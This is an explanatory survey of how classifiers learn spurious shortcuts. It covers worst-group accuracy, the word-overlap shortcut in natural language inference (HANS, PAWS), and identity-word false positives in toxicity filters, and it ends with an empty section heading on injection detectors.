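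Nagarajan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without private noise. They trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits and found that the shortest weight vector that fit them got longer as the number of training examples grew. They do not explain this growth, but a larger sample may include more difficult cases. So fitting only the minority by its core features takes a much shorter vector, of length $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$, than fitting every example by core features, which takes length $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$. A classifier can therefore keep its weight vector shorter by using the background for the majority and the core features for the minority.

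They call the gap between the two lengths a geometric skew. With $r = \lVert w_{\min}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ and a background feature of size 1, they prove that the weight on the background satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.01, the weight on the background is at least 0.8, so changing the background lowers a score by at least 1.6. That is enough to misclassify an example that scored 1 in training. If $r$ is 1, the weight can't be above zero. An experiment with the digits added a two-valued "background" to each image and reversed its relation to the label at test time. Test accuracy fell progressively as the proportion of training examples whose background matched the label rose from 50% to 100%.

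### Larger models

Memorisation takes model capacity, so larger models might do worse on rare subgroups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on the celebrity portraits, Waterbirds, and 3,000 synthetic examples, 90% of which had a spurious attribute that matched the label. They mostly reweighted the loss so that each of the four subgroups counted equally, however few examples it had, rather than using standard training. The table converts their error rates to accuracies, and "large" models are those large enough to fit every training example.

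| Data | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, large models | Standard training, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | 74.4% | falls below 40% | below 50% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best | about 56% |
| Synthetic examples | 71.5% | about 45% | below 52% |

With reweighting, larger models had higher average accuracy but lower worst-group accuracy. A small model can't memorise the minority examples, so when the minority counts as much as the majority, it can reach a low loss only by learning the core feature. A large model can fit every example, so reweighting hardly matters. In the two-weight model, for instance, once every score must be at least 1, counting an example ten times does not change the shortest weight vector that meets this condition.

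Under standard training, shown in the last column of the table, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. Memorisation can't be the reason in the small models. The synthetic data show the same effect as the earlier calculation with the model of Pan and colleagues. Even with unlimited data, the classifier with the highest possible average accuracy would get 98% right on the matching subgroups and only 46% on the mismatched ones, while one restricted to the core feature would get 84% on all of them.

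Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied standard training much more widely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several families of image network and of the language model BERT, starting from either random or pretrained weights. Larger models did not do worse on the worst subgroup in any of these settings. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Size made no clear difference on the portraits, and it did not help networks that started from random weights.

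The gains appeared only with pretraining, so they may come from a large pretrained network's better features and have little to do with its capacity. Pham and colleagues left that question open.

However, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed a theoretical setting where the quantity to be predicted depends on the input differently for the majority and the minority. In this setting, increasing the model's size always improves predictions for the minority. The cows and camels example is different because the same rule about the animal would work for everyone. This work suggests that size alone does not cause the failure under standard training, but that it can spoil a remedy based on reweighting.

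Sagawa and colleagues also discarded majority examples until all four subgroups were the same size. Only 3.4% of the portraits remained, but a large network trained on them reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst subgroup. The memorisation account predicts this kind of improvement, because the majority no longer outnumbers the exceptions and using the shortcut no longer reduces how many examples the network must memorise.

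### Stopping before the weights have settled

Gradient descent would reach the shortest vector only after unlimited time, and real training stops long before that. Nagarajan and colleagues found that another cause of failure, which they call a statistical skew, acts before gradient descent gets there.

At the start of training, every example has about the same loss, so the first step follows the average of the data. Suppose the background matches the animal in a fraction $p$ of the photographs. The first step then raises the weights on the animal and the background in the ratio 1 to $(2p-1)B$. With $p = 0.95$ and $B = 2$, the ratio is 1 to 1.8, and a camel on grass gets a score proportional to $1 - 2 \times 1.8 = -2.6$. The classifier therefore gets counterexamples wrong at first, even in the version without noise, where the final rule ignores the background.

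Later steps correct this very slowly. For $B = 1$ and a loss of $e^{-s}$, the weights can be worked out exactly. After a training time $t$, starting from zero, they are

$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\right],$$

$$w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\right].$$

The weight on the background rises towards $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, about 1.47 for the cows and camels, and never falls. The background loses influence only because the weight on the animal keeps growing. At $t = 100$, the background has 37% as much weight as the animal, and after ten thousand times as much training it still has 11%. In the general result of Nagarajan and colleagues, this ratio also shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and it shrinks more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

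To separate the effect of proportions from memorisation and geometry, researchers built a training set in which each image appeared once with a matching cue and once with a mismatched one. They then copied the matching images until these outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Copies add no new points, so the shortest weight vector that separates the classes does not change. Even so, networks trained on the ten-to-one set relied more on the cue, both with handwritten digits and with small colour photographs, so the proportions had an effect of their own.

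This may also help explain why worst-group accuracy in the 2019 Waterbirds experiment rose from 6.7% after one pass through the data to 60% after 300. A linear model with two features can't account for those numbers in a deep network, but it does predict that worst-group accuracy rises with training. It also suggests that stopping training early, as many people do to avoid overfitting, may leave the background with much of its initial influence.

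### A subgroup that is missing altogether

In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyse the last layer of a network, which receives each image as a list of numbers called an embedding. They assume that two of the four subgroups are missing from training, as when every cow is on grass and every camel on sand, and that the embeddings of each subgroup form a bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every subgroup.

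Two differences between cloud centres matter. The core difference, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$, runs from one label to the other on the same background, and the spurious difference, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, runs from one background to the other with the same label. Standard training sees only cows on grass and camels on sand, whose centres differ by the sum of the two, so it can't tell them apart. The error on the missing subgroups is then

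$$E = \Phi\left(\frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}} - \beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{2\lVert\beta\rVert_\Sigma}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the classifier's weight vector, $\lVert\beta\rVert_\Sigma$ measures how much the noise in the embeddings spreads its output, and $\Phi$ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Reliance on the spurious difference raises the error and reliance on the core difference lowers it. On the subgroups that training did include, both kinds of reliance lower the error.

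In the two-weight model with a standard amount of noise on each feature, the formula gives the following accuracies.

| $B$ | Subgroups in training | Missing subgroups | All subgroups, using only the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 74.9% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 84.1% |

The crossing point is still at $B = 1$, but noise makes the change gradual. Even a weak background cue somewhat reduces accuracy on the missing subgroups.

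The assumption of equally shaped clouds is strong, but Park and colleagues defend it with evidence that embeddings in deep networks nearly satisfy it. Their experiments also cover less extreme data. In one, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour correlated with the label, then removed one of the four combinations of label and colour from training. Standard training was 52.9% accurate on average and 9.7% accurate on the worst subgroup.

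More surprisingly, it did about as badly when the combination was only rare. Worst-group accuracy was 30.9% when colour matched the label in 80% of the training images, and 7.8%, 10.1% and 8.5% at 90%, 95% and 99%. The last three differ by no more than the variation between runs. But on Waterbirds, removing the last 5% of counterexamples had lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. The coloured digits are probably different because their core feature predicts the label poorly. Even the methods designed to ignore colour reached only about 74% on the worst subgroup, so colour was already the better predictor in training, and a few more or fewer exceptions could not change that.

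In principle, though, a rare subgroup is quite different from a missing one. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) asked whether a skewed choice of inputs can teach a model spurious features even when the labels are correct. They imagine an ideal dataset that contains every combination of label and attribute in equal shares, and a training set that differs from it only in how often each image occurs. Their learner extracts as little information from the images as it can while keeping everything relevant to the label.

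If every kind of picture in the ideal collection also occurs in the training set, however rarely, this learner finds the same features as it would in the ideal collection. If some kinds are missing, it may pick up spurious features or overlook core ones. A skewed input distribution can therefore create a shortcut by itself if it leaves out some kinds of picture entirely. The guarantee for rare subgroups applies only to an idealised learner, and Zhou and colleagues do not study how real training would find such features. The guarantee does not cover a network that memorises its exceptions or stops training early.

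Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most training photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green. The tint was unrelated to the animal, so it offered no visible shortcut. Yet when all the test photographs were green, a network's accuracy dropped by roughly 20 points or more. The researchers traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would notice by looking at the pictures. Checking whether each tint was equally common among cats and dogs would not have revealed the problem.

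### What it costs to remove the cue

Deleting a known spurious feature, for instance by cutting away the background, raises accuracy on the missing subgroups but lowers it on an ordinary test, as the last column of the table above shows. With $B = 2$, a classifier that uses only the animal is right on 84.1% of the missing subgroups instead of 9.0%, but its accuracy on an ordinary test falls from 98.7% to 84.1%. With $B = 0.5$, accuracy falls by less than three points on the ordinary test and rises by nine on the missing subgroups.

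*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies models that predict a number from very many features. It measures a model's reliance on the spurious part of an input by how strongly the output still varies with the original label after the core part has changed. Within its setting, the paper proves a trade-off between this reliance and the loss on ordinary test data, so some reliance can improve performance as long as the data stay the same.

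Khani and Liang argued in a 2020 paper, *Removing spurious features can hurt accuracy and affect groups disproportionately*, that deleting a misleading cue can lower accuracy more for some groups than for others. A developer who deletes a cue to protect one subgroup therefore has to check what happens to the rest. Accuracy drops only when the core feature leaves some doubt about the label, and it drops for the common subgroups, which make up most of an ordinary test set. A developer who chooses between models by their ordinary test scores will therefore tend to keep the one that uses the shortcut.

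## Sentence pairs with the counterexamples deleted

In some language tasks, the misleading cue consists of the same words as the evidence, so developers can't delete the cue and keep the evidence, as they can when they cut the background out of a photograph of an animal. The model has to learn from training examples when the cue misleads.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if it does, "contradiction" if the premise makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives two pairs with the same hypothesis.

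| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Answer from word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment (right) |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Entailment (wrong) |

Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis, so a classifier that treats this overlap as a sign of entailment predicts entailment for both. Overlap is the spurious attribute, and the core feature is who did what to whom.

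The usual training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 pairs written with the help of crowd workers. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that workers who needed an entailed sentence may have saved effort by reusing the premise's words. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailment pairs with complete overlap and only 261 non-entailment pairs, so the overlap rule is right on about 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 non-entailment pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation, without using word order.

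Complete overlap occurs in under 1% of MNLI pairs, but partial overlap also correlates with the label. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.33 for entailment pairs and 0.22 for the others.

### Two tests made of counterexamples

To test for the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, which has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The premise always contains every word of the hypothesis, but the correct label is entailment in only half of the pairs, so a classifier that relies on word overlap is 50% accurate. Some hypotheses rearrange words from the premise. Others copy an unbroken stretch of it ("The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced") or a complete clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does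 not imply "The artist slept"). HANS combines contradiction and neutral into one label, non-entailment.

The researchers trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model. All four did well on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS, they were right on almost every entailment pair but on fewer than 10% of the non-entailment pairs in most categories. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers also made mistakes, averaging 76% on a sample of HANS, but they did about equally well on both labels, which suggests that their mistakes did not come from relying on overlap.

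BERT's failure probably came from the training data rather than an inability to tell subjects from objects. Other research had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires that distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS.

The added data weakened one shortcut but could create another if it left out a different subgroup. In one version, the researchers left out passive premises that implied the hypothesis but kept many that did not. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that implied the hypothesis, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

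Paraphrase identification has a similar training set and test. QQP (Quora Question Pairs) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found about 1,000 QQP pairs with exactly the same words, and 80% of them were paraphrases. They made counterexamples by swapping words, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", and asked people to label the results. About 31% of the PAWS pairs made from QQP questions are paraphrases, so a classifier that always answers "paraphrase" scores about 31%.

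BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its PAWS score to 85.0% and left its QQP score unchanged. A simple model with almost no access to word order gained only one point from the same pairs, so counterexamples help only if the model can represent what distinguishes them from other pairs.

### What pretraining seemed to fix

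Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, asked why pretrained models do better on such tests. They compared two sizes of BERT with two sizes of RoBERTa, which has the same design but was pretrained on ten times as much text. They also trained one BERT from random weights. They trained each model on MNLI or QQP for up to 20 passes and kept the version with the best ordinary validation score. The table gives average accuracies over five runs, before any deletion.

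| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Earlier models got nearly all of the entailment half of HANS right. If these models did too, then BERT-base was right on about a quarter of the non-entailment half, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and RoBERTa-large was right on a little over half.

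On PAWS, pretraining made hardly any difference, and BERT-base even did worse with it than without it. If pretraining had taught these models that word order matters to meaning, and they had applied this to every task, it should have helped on both tests.

### The deletion experiment

Tu and colleagues suspected that the pretrained models were learning from the few counterexamples in MNLI. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, while McCoy and colleagues counted 261. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) later counted 241 in almost the same data. The counts may differ because the researchers matched words in different ways.

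To test their idea, Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailment pairs by the percentage of the hypothesis's words that also occurred in the premise. They deleted increasing numbers of pairs, starting with the highest percentages, then retrained the models and tested them on HANS. As a control, they deleted the same numbers of pairs at random.

HANS accuracy fell for every model as more counterexamples were removed, while random deletion barely changed it. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest.

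The 6.4% appears to be a share of the whole training set. That would be about 25,000 pairs, which is nearly a tenth of all the non-entailment pairs and far more than the 727 clearest counterexamples. The deletion must therefore have also removed many pairs with high but incomplete overlap, which made overlap a more reliable sign of entailment among the remaining pairs. Random deletion does not change that relationship. The experiment shows that the models needed high-overlap non-entailment pairs, but it can't separate the effect of losing the 727 counterexamples from the effect of the stronger correlation in the remaining data.

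A smaller deletion in the same paper is easier to interpret. Training BERT-base on QQP together with several other datasets, including MNLI, raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. The researchers then deleted negatively labeled pairs with complete overlap from either QQP or MNLI.

| Deleted from the training data | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 45.9% |
| 228 random QQP pairs | 91.3% | 44.3% |
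| 228 QQP counterexamples | 91.3% | 38.2% |
| 727 random MNLI pairs | 91.4% | 45.0% |
| 727 MNLI counterexamples | 91.3% | 44.3% |

Deleting the 228 QQP counterexamples, about 0.06% of that dataset, removed most of the benefit of the additional datasets, but the QQP score did not reflect the loss. Deleting the MNLI counterexamples made at most a small difference. Evidence against the overlap rule in one task therefore did little to correct the model in the other, even though both tasks require comparing the meanings of two sentences. Leaving all of HANS out of the additional training data also lowered PAWS accuracy by only 0.6 points.

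Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model learn from a few counterexamples, but that the model still needs some. BERT's results in the earlier HANS experiment fit this conclusion. Pretraining had given BERT information about subjects and objects, but MNLI contained too little evidence that this information mattered for inference. RoBERTa-large did better, so much more pretraining might eventually reduce the dependence on counterexamples.

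### Why HANS was easier than PAWS

If pretrained models learn from counterexamples, the few hundred in QQP should have helped on PAWS too. Tu and colleagues argue that these counterexamples are harder to learn from, so a model needs more of them.

They checked this by training models directly on the tests, with about 12,000 examples from each. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on held-out HANS pairs. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly, to only about 90% even with all the training examples. PAWS sentences were longer than HANS sentences, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2, and their grammar was more deeply nested. Within PAWS, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base also did worse on longer and more deeply nested sentences.

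HANS may also be unusually easy to learn because its pairs come from only 30 templates. A model that has seen a few examples from each can learn the templates without learning much about word order in general. Given this difference between the tests, a developer can't assume that the number of counterexamples that fixed one shortcut will fix another.

### Why accuracy on counterexamples keeps rising

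Ordinary accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until around the tenth. Tu and colleagues explained the delay by tracking BERT-base's training loss separately on all MNLI pairs and on the non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. The loss on these counterexamples fell more slowly than the average loss and took more than 15 passes to approach zero.

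As in the two-weight model, the correction comes slowly. Once the model gets most pairs right, the counterexamples make up a larger share of the remaining loss and have more influence on each step, but they are too few to change the ordinary score much. Accuracy on held-out counterexamples also rose until about the tenth pass, so the improvement was not just memorisation.

Tu and colleagues report that BERT-base scored 53.8% on HANS in earlier work and 62.5% after their longer training. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) measured 52% for BERT-base, which answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 52.4% overall and 9.5% on non-entailment pairs whose hypothesis rearranges the premise's words.

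Accuracy also varies widely by chance between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports accuracies from 5% to 55% on those rearranged pairs for models with similar MNLI scores. A single run on HANS is therefore weak evidence, and the five-run averages of Tu and colleagues are more useful.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues gave the counterexamples more influence without first identifying the shortcut. They trained a simple model and recorded which examples it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. Among these "forgettable" examples in MNLI, non-entailment pairs had more overlap than entailment pairs, the reverse of the usual relationship. After ordinary training, the researchers trained BERT again on only the forgettable examples. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, compared with 63.6% after extra training on the same number of random examples. PAWS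 accuracy rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, though results varied considerably between runs. These gains show that the original training data contained evidence against the shortcut that ordinary training had not fully used. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MNLI and 1.9 on QQP.

### Larger language models after fine-tuning

Models much larger than BERT still learn the overlap shortcut when they are fine-tuned, meaning that a pretrained model is trained further on a particular task. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a small subset of MNLI. The model scored 92.0% on MNLI and 99.9% on the entailment half of HANS, but only 39.2% on the non-entailment half. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.8%, 99.2% and 45.1% on the same three measures.

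These models had several billion adjustable numbers, compared with 110 million in BERT-base, and did better on MNLI than any of the 2020 models. But they scored 69.6% and 72.2% on HANS as a whole, below RoBERTa-large's 77.1%. They were trained on less MNLI data, which could explain much of the gap. By Zhang and Pavlick's count, a random sample of 10,000 MNLI pairs would include only about six non-entailment pairs with complete overlap. The comparison shows that a high MNLI score and extensive pretraining don't prevent shortcuts, though not that larger models are more prone to them.

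Gao and colleagues also tried explaining the right rule in words during training. Their method rewards correct answers given alongside a description of the right approach, and discourages the model from fitting the answers when the recommended approach is misleading. It raised non-entailment accuracy to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen, so both models still got about half of the counterexamples wrong.

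Zhang and Pavlick came closer to repeating the deletion experiment with a large language model. They took versions of Llama-2-7B, most of which they had already fine-tuned on MNLI, and trained them further on synthetic pairs. In one set, every entailment pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap rule fell towards zero as training continued. This test is more extreme than deleting counterexamples from MNLI because the set also lacked entailment pairs without complete overlap, so overlap predicted both labels perfectly.

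Their unfiltered synthetic data had a less consistent effect. It generally improved performance on HANS less, or harmed it more, than the same amount of original MNLI data, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected. The generator, a Llama model fine-tuned on MNLI, reproduced the skew in its training data. Of its pairs with complete overlap, 92% had the entailment label, compared with 90% in the original data.

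Automatic generation may therefore be a poor way to fill this gap unless developers check for the missing pairs. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), researchers told an automatic rewriter to alter MNLI pairs in various ways, including increasing their overlap. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were HANS-style non-entailment pairs with complete overlap. New datasets can have the same skew. Even after filtering, *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, has the most overlap in its entailment pairs. A rule based only on overlap scores 54% on the normal set and 40% on the hard one in weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

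### Prompts that leave the rule open

A user can also give a language model a task without changing its weights by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. These examples act like a very small training set and can have the same kind of gap. If every example with complete overlap has the answer "entailment", both the overlap rule and the correct rule fit the examples.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models, now several generations old, with prompts in which two features predicted the answers equally well. The models clearly favored some features over others. For instance, they tended to follow sentiment rather than punctuation, which is probably what the user would want. Instructions and more meaningful answer words could shift these preferences, but the strongest were hard to override. An ambiguous prompt is therefore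 less likely to cause a failure if the model already favors the feature the user has in mind.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 similarly ambiguous arithmetic examples. Each had two inputs, such as 8 and 12, and an answer halfway between them, here 10. "Add 2 to the first input" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fitted every example. The researchers then tested the model on inputs such as 17 and 5, for which the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, it followed the first rule on 65.3% of the test examples and the second on 34.7%. Adding a sentence to each training example to say which input mattered did not make the model reliably follow the intended rule. When tested without that sentence, its accuracy was 54.2% if the first input was the right one and 51.6% if it was the second. The researchers' method of contrasting a right and a wrong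 description raised these figures to 96.3% and 100%.

Prompted models that have not been fine-tuned on MNLI can do much better on HANS, at least if they are large enough. Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to judge the pairs without any solved examples, and it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Adding five examples from each test's own training data made little difference. But a random set of five HANS examples usually includes at least one counterexample, so this did not test an ambiguous prompt. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS with a few solved examples, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

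A higher HANS score does not necessarily mean that a model understands the sentences better. When Min and colleagues added a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They traced the HANS gain to these representations, which exaggerated small differences between sentences and so made the model answer "non-entailment" more often. This helps on pairs that look misleadingly similar but hurts on genuine entailments.

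Evidence from other tasks suggests that word overlap still affects some prompted models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do better on inference pairs with more overlap and shorter sentences, and that overlap may explain their strong scores on metaphors. This is a correlation, and pairs with less overlap may be harder for other reasons.

*JustLogic* (2025), a test of logical deduction, allows a more direct check. Its questions ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph, and statements with the answer "uncertain" usually do not appear in the paragraph. A rule based on this difference and on negation phrases scores 71.8% from the text alone. The researchers rescored the models on questions where checking whether the statement appears in the paragraph could not help. The weaker models lost much more accuracy than the strongest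 one, and GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points. The original test had therefore understated GPT-5.5's lead over the weaker models.

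## Filters that never saw the harmless cases

A filter is a classifier that decides whether to let a text through. It can flag harmless text (a false positive) or let harmful text pass (a miss). In the sentence-pair experiments, every deleted counterexample had the same label. Filters can have a similar gap, because some words are common in harmful text and the training data may contain few harmless texts that use them.

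Such a gap produces false positives and very few extra misses. Suppose a filter weighs a word $w$ separately from the rest of the text. The word then multiplies the odds of "harmful", just as grass multiplied the odds of "cow":

$$\text{odds}(\text{harmful} \mid \text{rest}, w) = \text{odds}(\text{harmful} \mid \text{rest}) \times \frac{P(w \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

If harmless uses of the word are scarce, the fraction is large, and the word pushes every text that contains it towards "harmful", including the harmless ones. Texts without the word are hardly affected, because most texts of either kind lack it and its absence is therefore very weak evidence.

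### Identity words in toxic comments

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied this problem in a filter for Wikipedia's discussion pages. They trained it on 127,820 comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Early versions of the filter gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

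The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the ordinary test set, the presence of "gay" multiplied the odds that a comment was toxic by about 13, and its absence multiplied them by 0.97. The word "black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments. On the same assumption, its presence multiplied the odds by about 1.2, and roughly 270 harmless training comments contained "gay", so harmless comments with that word were under-represented rather than missing.

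To fill the gap, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected identity terms. They assumed that article text was harmless, and people who checked 1,000 examples judged 99.5% of them harmless. Toxic comments tended to be short, so the researchers balanced the data separately for each range of lengths. Otherwise, a filter might still have associated short comments containing these terms with toxicity. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages.

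To measure false positives on these words, they built a second test from templates. They inserted 51 identity terms into harmless sentences such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and into openly hateful ones. This gave 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, with the same sentences for every term. They then added up the differences between the false-positive rate for each term and the overall rate:

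$$\text{False-positive gap} = \sum_{t \in T} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\right|,$$

where $T$ is the set of terms. The gap is zero if the filter flags harmless sentences equally often whichever term they contain. A second sum does the same for misses. The table also gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

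| Measure | Original data | Plus random passages | Plus passages with identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive gap | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Miss gap | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC, ordinary test | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template test | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The false-positive gap fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose slightly with the random ones, so adding harmless text helped only when it contained the relevant terms. Scores on the ordinary test barely changed. The gap is a sum of differences across 51 terms, so it can't exceed 51 for a single model. The published sums are higher, so they probably cover all ten models trained for each version. If so, the average difference per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. Much of the problem remained, perhaps because encyclopedia articles are a poor substitute for harmless comments.

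### CivilComments

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million comments from online forums with their paper *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The dataset is now widely used under the name CivilComments. People rated every comment for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, also recorded which identities the comment mentioned. Raters could recognise a reference to an identity even without a standard term for it, as in "same-sex marriage".

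About 8% of all the comments were toxic, compared with 15% of those that mentioned men and 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. So even most comments that mentioned homosexuality were harmless, and a filter had thousands of these counterexamples to learn from. But the mention was still evidence of toxicity, because it raised the odds more than fourfold.

Borkan and colleagues proposed three measures of how well a filter's scores separate toxic comments from harmless ones when an identity $g$ is involved. Let $f$ be the toxicity score, let $x^+$ and $x^-$ be random toxic and harmless comments that do not mention $g$, and let $x_g^+$ and $x_g^-$ be random ones that do. Then

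$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = \Pr\left(f(x_g^-) < f(x_g^+)\right),$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = \Pr\left(f(x_g^-) < f(x^+)\right),$$

$$\text{BNSP AUC} = \Pr\left(f(x^-) < f(x_g^+)\right).$$

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP stands for "background negative, subgroup positive". A low BPSN AUC means harmless comments about the group score too high, which leads to false positives. A low BNSP AUC means toxic comments about the group score too low, which leads to false negatives.

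They applied these measures to two versions of Perspective, a public service that scores comments for toxicity. The developers had built the later version with the repair method of Dixon and colleagues. These are the results on template sentences:

| Word | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version | BNSP AUC, first version | BNSP AUC, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
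| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

In more than half of the comparisons, the first version gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher score than a toxic sentence about another group. Yet the subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so among sentences with the word, the filter almost always ranked the toxic ones higher. Both results follow from the formula if the word raises every score by a similar amount. The filter could tell toxic sentences from harmless ones, but no single cut-off worked both for sentences with the word and for sentences without it.

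The improvement was smaller on real comments. Scores improved mainly for short comments, where the developers had added most of the new harmless examples, and changed little for comments of all lengths taken together. Even among short comments, scores did not improve for those about Black and Asian people, and the developers had added no harmless examples for those groups. This supports the idea that the missing examples caused the false positives, since the scores improved roughly where the developers had added new ones.

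Later benchmarks use CivilComments to measure worst-group accuracy, where each subgroup pairs one of eight identities with one of the two labels. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, standard training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst subgroup. In 2023, Yang and colleagues measured 63.2% on the worst subgroup.

These figures do not necessarily measure false positives. Toxic comments are rare, which by itself makes a classifier favour "harmless" and miss toxic comments, so the worst subgroup could be a toxic one. Yang and colleagues classify CivilComments as a case of class imbalance and attribute imbalance rather than spurious correlation. Interpreting the figures therefore requires the worst subgroup's label, which *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) gives for one training run. Accuracy in that run was lowest, at 44.0%,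 on non-toxic comments labelled as mentioning Black people, which means the model flagged 56% of these harmless comments.

### Trigger words in injection detectors

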